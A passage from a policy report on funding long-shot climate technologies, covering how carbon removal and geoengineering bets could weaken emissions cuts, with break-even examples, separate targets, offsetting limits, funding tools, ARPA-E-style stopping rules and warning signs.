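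**Development** means designing the aircraft, choosing the particles and preparing to deploy. It is the only choice that would shorten the wait in an emergency, which is a serious argument for it if warming turns out worse than expected. But it also faces the strongest objections. It would give the countries that own the fleet a power that nobody has agreed how to control. In Acemoglu and Rafey's model, confidence in a technology holds back clean investment, and a working fleet would create far more confidence than simulations would.

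The evidence most clearly supports funding modelling and monitoring, because their results are useful whether governments use the technology, ban it or defend themselves against it. Funding outdoor tests is a closer call and depends on the experiment. Development is hard to justify while model results differ on who would lose rain and governments can't agree even to set up an expert group. It would also cost far more than research, so funders would again have to compare it with spending on emissions cuts.

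## Set limits, safeguards and stopping rules

A funder who backs long shots can lose the money and also weaken emissions cuts. Weaker cuts can be a much larger loss than the money, so it helps to know how much a set of projects could weaken them before the projects did more harm than good.

### How much weakening is too much

The figures in this example are invented. The twenty removal projects that all need the same government to pay have a 37% chance of at least one success. Suppose a success would remove 100 GtCO2 over the century, so the expected removal is 37 GtCO2. Suppose also that countries plan emissions cuts that would keep 500 GtCO2 out of the air. If the projects weaken those cuts by more than 37 GtCO2, or 7.4%, they leave more carbon dioxide in the air on average than if nobody had funded them.

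A loss of 7.4% is equivalent to a short delay. If every country followed its planned path to net zero but started a year late, the world would emit an extra year's worth of CO2 at today's level, about 40 GtCO2. A delay of eleven months would therefore cancel the expected benefit.

The calculation covers only tonnes of CO2, so it leaves out the cost of the projects and the money people save by cutting less. A funder also has to apply its own share to both the benefit and the deterrence. If its money accounts for a fifth of the chance of success, it can claim only 7.4 GtCO2, and its break-even point falls to 1.5% of the cuts. But then only the deterrence its own money adds counts against it, which may be close to zero for a small grant in a crowded field.

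The tolerable loss is smaller when damage rises faster than warming. If the projects fail, the world has the extra emissions and no removal, so it is hotter than if they succeed, and each extra tonne does more harm there. Let x be the cuts lost, in GtCO2, and r the harm a tonne does after failure divided by the harm it does after success. The projects break even when

63% × r × x = 37% × (100 − x)

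The left side is the expected harm from failure, and the right side is the expected benefit of success after subtracting the lost cuts.

| Harm per tonne after failure, compared with success | Cuts the world can afford to lose | Share of planned cuts |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 37 GtCO2 | 7.4% |
| 1.5 times | 28 GtCO2 | 5.6% |
| Twice | 23 GtCO2 | 4.5% |
| Three times | 16 GtCO2 | 3.3% |

If damage rises with the square of warming, the ratio in this example stays close to 1 and the limit stays close to 7.4%, because removing 100 GtCO2 lowers the temperature by only 0.05°C at UNEP's rate. The lower rows would apply only if damage rose more abruptly, for example because of a tipping point that the world crosses only if the projects fail.

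Fusion and geothermal projects can weaken other emissions cuts more before the expected harm outweighs the benefit. The prospect of cheap clean power mainly tempts people to delay building other clean power, so it puts fewer of the planned cuts at risk. If clean electricity accounts for 200 of the 500 GtCO2, losing 37 GtCO2 would take an 18.5% fall in those cuts. These projects also don't all depend on one government. Twenty independent projects with a 5% chance each have a 64% chance of at least one success, which raises the break-even point to 64 GtCO2, or 12.8% of all cuts. The looser limit assumes that the plants open in time, since a fusion plant that starts in 2060 has less coal left to replace.

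Solar geoengineering needs a tighter limit than carbon removal. Its cooling lasts only as long as the spraying continues, but the extra carbon dioxide emitted if cuts are abandoned stays in the air for centuries. Treating 0.05°C of cooling as equal to 100 GtCO2 of removal would therefore overstate the value of solar geoengineering.

Nobody can directly measure how much funding for long-shot technologies weakens emissions cuts, because nobody can observe the cuts that governments would otherwise have made. A funder therefore has to block the ways this weakening happens.

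### Separate targets for cuts and removals

Most countries set a single net target that combines emissions and removals. Suppose a country that emits 100 million tonnes a year promises to reach a net 10 million. It could cut its emissions to 10 million, or cut them to 40 million and plan to remove 30 million. Both plans would meet the target, but if the removal fails, the second leaves the country emitting 40 million.

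According to WRI, a country can set separate targets for gross emissions and removal within its net target. If the country in the example promised to cut emissions to 15 million tonnes and remove 5 million, it would be left at 15 million if the removal failed. Separate targets thus prevent substitution and failure, in which planned removal replaces cuts and then doesn't happen. They also help keep up the carbon price, because companies can't use removals instead of permits to meet their obligations.

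Carbon Market Watch (2026) wants the EU to set a separate target for permanent removal as it decides what each member state must contribute to the 2040 goal. Ampah, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling carbon removal without delaying emission reductions*, say governments should require removal and emissions cuts at the same time, so that removal grows while cuts continue.

The usual economic objection to separate targets is that they waste money, because a single carbon price gives the cheapest mix by leading companies to cut emissions until removing the next tonne is cheaper than avoiding it. The Potsdam Institute's *Policymakers should set a separate volume target for planetary waste management* (2025) describes a test of this in REMIND, a computer model of the energy system, economy and climate. A single price led to about 7 GtCO2 of removal a year by 2050. Setting a removal target well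 below that level raised the cost of the transition by less than 10%.

*Separating CO2 emission from removal targets comes with limited cost impacts* (Merfort, Strefler and colleagues, 2025) found that the lower target also reduced total emissions, the public cost of removal and the need for underground storage. It did not reduce the demand for plant material, and it raised the carbon price on emissions, which some governments would find hard to defend. Every run assumed that the world meets the 1.5°C limit and reaches net-zero carbon dioxide in 2050. The study therefore answers the objection about cost but can't show whether separate targets would stop a reluctant government from delaying.

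A weaker alternative is to let removal credits into a carbon market but withdraw one permit for each, so that companies as a group can't emit more. Sandbag, a climate think tank in Brussels, argues that this would have side effects and would stop working in the EU after 2038. A regulator can withdraw permits only while some are left, and the EU's cap was on course to fall almost to zero around then. The European Commission's July 2026 proposal to lower the cap more slowly would postpone the problem.

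### Limits on what removals may offset

A second safeguard restricts which emissions a removal can cancel out. Under the like-for-like principle, a company that burns fossil fuel can offset the carbon dioxide only by putting the same amount into storage that lasts as long as the original deposit, such as deep rock. Planting trees can offset only the carbon that people release from forests and soils. It can't offset fossil carbon, which had been underground for millions of years, because the forest may burn within decades.

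The rule stops companies from buying cheap removal credits instead of cutting emissions. *Responsibility for emissions and mitigation capability should guide use of carbon removal* (Gidden, Ganti and colleagues, 2026) reports that credits for conventional removal, such as replanting forests, cost $12–16 a tonne, while those for newer methods cost from $111 to $1,608. The carbon price in climate scenarios is around $60 in 2030, so a company would save money by buying forest credits instead of cutting, but not by buying the newer kind. By 2050 the modelled price is about $300, and many of the newer credits would also be cheaper than cutting. The rule would then no longer deter companies through cost, so governments also need to limit the quantity of credits.

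Even expensive carbon removal could tempt drivers to keep their petrol cars. Höglund, Mitchell-Larson and Delerce (2023) calculate in *How to avoid carbon removal delaying emissions reductions*, a paper for Carbon Gap, that offsetting a litre of petrol at $200 a tonne would cost about 50 cents. That is around a quarter of the pump price in many European countries. Many drivers might pay it rather than switch to electric cars, and the world would then need removal for emissions it could have avoided.

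The Science Based Targets initiative, which checks companies' climate plans, requires a company to cut its emissions by at least 90% and allows carbon removal only for the last 10%. Höglund and his co-authors cite this as a good model, but for distant targets they prefer a range to a fixed percentage because nobody knows how cheap removal or emissions cuts will become.

Any such limit depends on which emissions count as "hard to abate". Gidden and colleagues find six meanings of the phrase. The obstacle may be technical, as with the carbon dioxide that limestone releases in a cement kiln, or it may be cost, missing infrastructure, politics, culture or the livelihoods of producers. A government could therefore apply the label to farm emissions just to avoid a conflict with farmers. Estimates of the emissions that will remain when the world reaches net-zero carbon dioxide have also fallen,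 from around 11 GtCO2 a year in the 2014 scenarios to about 7 in those of 2022, as modellers included more ways to cut. A country that had fixed its allowance in 2014 would now be allowed to emit far more than it needs to.

Because methane breaks down quickly, a strict reading of like-for-like lets a farm or gas company balance its methane emissions with temporary storage in trees. Carbon Market Watch's *Why carbon removal policies must go beyond unrefined like-for-like approaches* (2025) criticises governments for using this reasoning to avoid methane cuts, even though these would slow warming quickly. A government can close this loophole by also setting a separate target for methane.

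### Does the split confuse policy?

Some researchers think these safeguards should not separate emissions cuts from carbon removals. Möllersten, Dufour and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying carbon removals in the context of offsetting for sub-global net-zero targets*, point out that preventing a tonne of emissions has the same effect on the atmosphere as removing a tonne. They think a company can therefore use credits for either to claim that it adds nothing to the atmosphere.

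The labels are also unreliable. The supplement to *Opposing Carbon Dioxide Removals and emissions reductions confuses mitigation policies*, a 2026 preprint, examines twelve methods that credit-issuing bodies class wholly or partly as removal. Only five clearly take carbon out of the air in every case. The biochar method accepts only plant waste, which would have absorbed its carbon anyway, so turning it into charcoal prevents an emission rather than removing carbon from the air. In *Clarifying what is meant by greenhouse gas ‘removals’*, Brander, Broekhoff and Bryson (2026) also warn that people use "removal" for many different activities.

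This is a strong objection to treating every credit labelled "removal" as special, but a weaker one to separate targets, which are mainly meant to keep governments from replacing cuts they can make now with removals they hope to make later. A government could meet the objection by publishing a list of what counts under each target and counting removals only once the carbon is stored. The *Review of Economics and Policies of Carbon Dioxide Removal* reports that researchers still dispute whether to separate the targets but agree that countries' removal plans need to be clearer.

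### Plan for little removal, but pay for it early

Governments can also expect less from carbon removal without investing less in it. *Emerging carbon dioxide removal strategies can help combat climate change*, from the University of Maryland's Center for Global Sustainability, describes a modelling study in which policymakers first choose how much removal to plan for, then learn how much is possible.

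If policymakers plan for little carbon removal and then find that it works at large scale, they can hold warming in 2100 to 1.5°C, and fossil fuel use for electricity falls by 81% by 2050. If they plan for a lot, find that it doesn't work and fail to change course, warming reaches 2.4°C. The 0.9°C difference exaggerates the value of low expectations, because the two cases also differ in whether removal works and whether policymakers act on what they learn. The direction of the result still agrees with Grant et al.'s finding that even a 20% chance of failure justifies much faster emissions cuts.

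Low expectations are no reason to wait, though. Höglund and his co-authors calculate that to reach 1.5 GtCO2 of removal a year, a million-tonne plant would have to open every week for 28 years. A government that waited until it had made all the cheap cuts would start decades too late.

The same paper warns of "removal deterrence", where people block carbon removal for fear that it will weaken emissions cuts, but emissions stay high anyway. Safeguards can cause this if they make every project wait for perfect rules. In the break-even calculation, a delay that halves the chance of success also halves the expected benefit.

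### Carbon Gap's twelve proposals

Höglund and his co-authors sort their proposals by when countries use removal. The last column adds an interpretation, not found in their paper, of which form of deterrence each proposal would mainly limit.

| Stage | Proposal | Form it mainly limits |
|---|---|---|
| Before net zero | 1. Remove obstacles to cuts, such as a lack of car chargers | All forms, by making cuts easier |
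| | 2. Set separate, fixed targets for cuts and removals | Substitution and failure |
| | 3. Regulate companies' climate claims | Imagined offsets |
| | 4. Require like-for-like offsetting | Substitution and failure |
| | 5. Support removal now | Substitution and failure |
| At net zero | 6. Set near-term cuts based on the remaining carbon budget | Substitution and failure |
| | 7. Plan for only a limited amount of removal | Substitution and failure |
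| | 8. Agree when removal may replace cuts | Imagined offsets |
| After net zero | 9. Set targets that avoid or minimise overshoot | Substitution and failure |
| | 10. Demand detailed public removal plans | Imagined offsets |
| | 11. Share out responsibility for reversing overshoot | Imagined offsets |
| | 12. Count emissions from a country's imports and exports | Rebounds |

The earlier proposals are easier to carry out than the later ones. A ministry can build chargers and set two targets without anyone's agreement, but dividing responsibility for overshoot among countries needs a treaty. The United States would owe the most removal if countries divided it by past emissions, and China would owe the most if they divided it by ability to pay. Carbon Gap promotes removal, so it has an interest in showing that governments can manage the risk, though most of its proposals would restrict how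 companies use removal.

The twelfth proposal is the only one aimed mainly at rebounds, the new emissions that a technology causes. It would make Norway responsible for the oil it exports. A funder can limit rebounds more directly by refusing to pay for carbon dioxide that companies use to push out more oil, or by subtracting the oil's emissions from the tonnes it counts.

Statements of good intent give the least protection. Markusson et al. rank them from claims that removal "buys time", through bare calls to "do both", to statements that put emissions cuts first. They argue that a bare promise does little because it lets the audience believe removal could contribute more than emissions cuts. They argue from examples and did not test how voters or ministers respond. They recommend stating how much each remedy can contribute, which sectors may still emit and until when, and which industries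 have obstructed cuts. They accept that careful wording can't stop removal from deterring emissions cuts without public planning, regulation and separate targets.

### Choose a funding tool by what it pays for

The way a funder pays also affects the risk. A research grant funds a team's work, while a prize rewards a result. An advance purchase pays for a product before the factory exists or runs at scale, and a demonstration grant funds a first full-size plant.

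| Tool | Who loses most if the project fails | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Research grant | The funder | An idea without a working prototype |
| Prize | The competing teams | A goal that several teams could reach and judges can measure |
| Advance purchase | The supplier and its investors | A method that works but has no customers |
| Demonstration plant | The funder and the plant's owners | A design that is ready to build but has no proven cost |

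Research grants put few emissions cuts at risk because they are small and involve no promise to cut or remove a set amount of CO2. The risk comes from publicity, so a funder can require teams to publish the full range of their cost estimates and state what those estimates leave out.

**Prizes** cost the funder nothing if nobody wins, but teams need money before they can compete. If ten equally good teams compete for $50 million, each can expect $5 million on average and has little reason to spend more than that. That can be enough for a cheap test of a new mineral, but not for a billion-dollar fusion machine.

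**Advance purchases** of carbon removal give a supplier a contract to show its lenders. At the $559 a tonne that the buyers' group Frontier agreed to pay in Oman, its $1.8 billion fund would buy about 3.2 million tonnes, or what the world emits in about 40 minutes. The purchases are therefore worth making only if they help later plants become cheaper. If a buyer also subtracts the tonnes from its own emissions, the contract can give it a reason to cut less. A public funder can avoid this by buying removal without letting anyone count it as an offset.

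Allen and Chay (2026), of the non-profit CarbonPlan, argue in *Let's reframe the CDR policy conversation* that the offset market has distorted the choice of technologies. Carbon removal start-ups earn money by selling credits, so policy discussions focus on the number of tonnes. Allen and Chay would first ask whether a method could still remove carbon in a world that has nearly stopped emitting. Some methods depend on industries that may not exist by then, and a funder could buy many tonnes through these methods without getting closer to net-negative emissions.

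**Demonstration plants** are the only way to learn what a large plant costs, but funders can also lose the most on them, as happened with the cancelled American coal projects. They are visible and expensive enough to take significant money from emissions cuts, so they need the firmest stopping rules.

### Stop projects that fail their tests

Staged funding works only if a project's results change the decision to keep funding it. Suppose a project has a 5% chance of success, and a test that a technology that will succeed would pass 80% of the time, while one that won't would pass 20% of the time. If the project passes, its chance of success rises to about 17%. If it fails, the chance falls to about 1.3%. The hypothetical $1 billion programme needed a 3.5% chance to break even, so a funder should pay for a final stage of that size only if the project passes.

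An easy test is much less useful. If 90% of projects that would succeed pass it, but so do 70% of those that would fail, passing raises a project's chance of success from 5% to only 6.3%. Grant recipients who write their own milestones have an incentive to choose easy ones, so the funder should set them.

The Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), which funds high-risk energy research for the US government, actively manages projects after funding them, whereas most public funders interfere little once they have awarded a grant. *Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) describes how ARPA-E's staff manage risk by abandoning projects, or by shrinking or expanding their budgets or timetables. According to Physics Today, staff can use their own discretion to end a project that isn't progressing. The Bipartisan Policy Center, which supports the agency's funding, says ARPA-E's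 teams analyse future costs early, so managers have evidence when they cancel a project.

Results from ARPA-E projects are encouraging but limited. ITIF (2018), a technology policy think tank in Washington, cites research that found an average of 0.52 patents and 2.42 scientific publications per project. Those figures measure invention, but a new technology helps the climate only if people use it.

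In later work, Goldstein and Kearney found that ARPA-E's programme directors tend to fund proposals that divide the expert reviewers. These projects did not perform significantly worse in the short term. A funder who picks only proposals with high average scores will reject a long shot that one reviewer thinks brilliant and another thinks hopeless.

Physics Today also reports on a study of start-ups, and quotes Goldstein rejecting the assumption that high-risk projects waste more public money: "It's important to know that's not the case." ARPA-E objected that the study left out companies that grew out of university research the agency had funded.

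None of this isolates the effect of cancelling projects, because ARPA-E also has unusually independent managers. The National Academies concluded that its management features don't ensure success and that a program without them wouldn't necessarily fail. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues think the ARPA-E model suits young technologies at the start of a long run of improvement. It should therefore work better for new ways to capture carbon dioxide than for a plant like Stratos, whose owners have spent most of the money before the first real test.

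Projects are hardest to cancel when they are large and politically popular. The Department of Energy had stages and spending limits for its coal projects too, but senior officials overrode them. A funder can make such overrides harder by publishing the milestones before the first payment, asking people outside the programme to judge them, and requiring a public explanation for any exception. Whoever decides whether to continue should compare the remaining cost with the remaining chance of success and ignore the money already spent. As with outdoor geoengineering tests, the milestones should include a result that would count against the method.

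If there is evidence that a long shot is weakening emissions cuts, the better first step is to take the tonnes expected from it out of the climate plan and restore the cuts, rather than cancel the research. Cancelling it would not bring back the lost cuts and could destroy something useful. If a government refuses to do this, a foundation has good reason to move its money to work that nobody can count towards a target.

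### Warning signs

In Oxford Smith School's *A reckless gamble*, the climate researcher Rupert Stuart-Smith calls countries "overwhelmingly intransparent and ambiguous" about how they will meet their targets. Outsiders therefore have to look for indirect signs that removal is replacing cuts. One sign from the list below is weak evidence, because a government may be cutting slowly for other reasons. Several together justify a closer look, especially if they appear soon after a new technology is announced.

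| Warning sign | What to do |
|---|---|
| A plan gives only a net figure | Ask for emissions and removals separately, year by year |
| A new version of the plan has more removal and higher gross emissions | Ask the government to restore the earlier cuts |
| More industries appear on the "hard-to-abate" list | Ask what the obstacle is and what would overcome it |
| Planned removal far exceeds what companies have built or are building | Count only plants that have funding |
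| The target becomes looser if removal falls short | Write replacement cuts into the law |
| A minister or company mentions a future technology when postponing a clean project | Check whether the project would otherwise have gone ahead |
| Promoters quote only their lowest cost estimate | Publish the whole range beside the latest prices paid |
| Captured carbon dioxide goes mainly to oil fields | Subtract the emissions from the extra oil |
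| Money for long shots comes from the budget for cuts | Compare what the next dollar would achieve in each |
| A project misses its milestones but keeps its funding | Stop the payments until outside reviewers have judged it |
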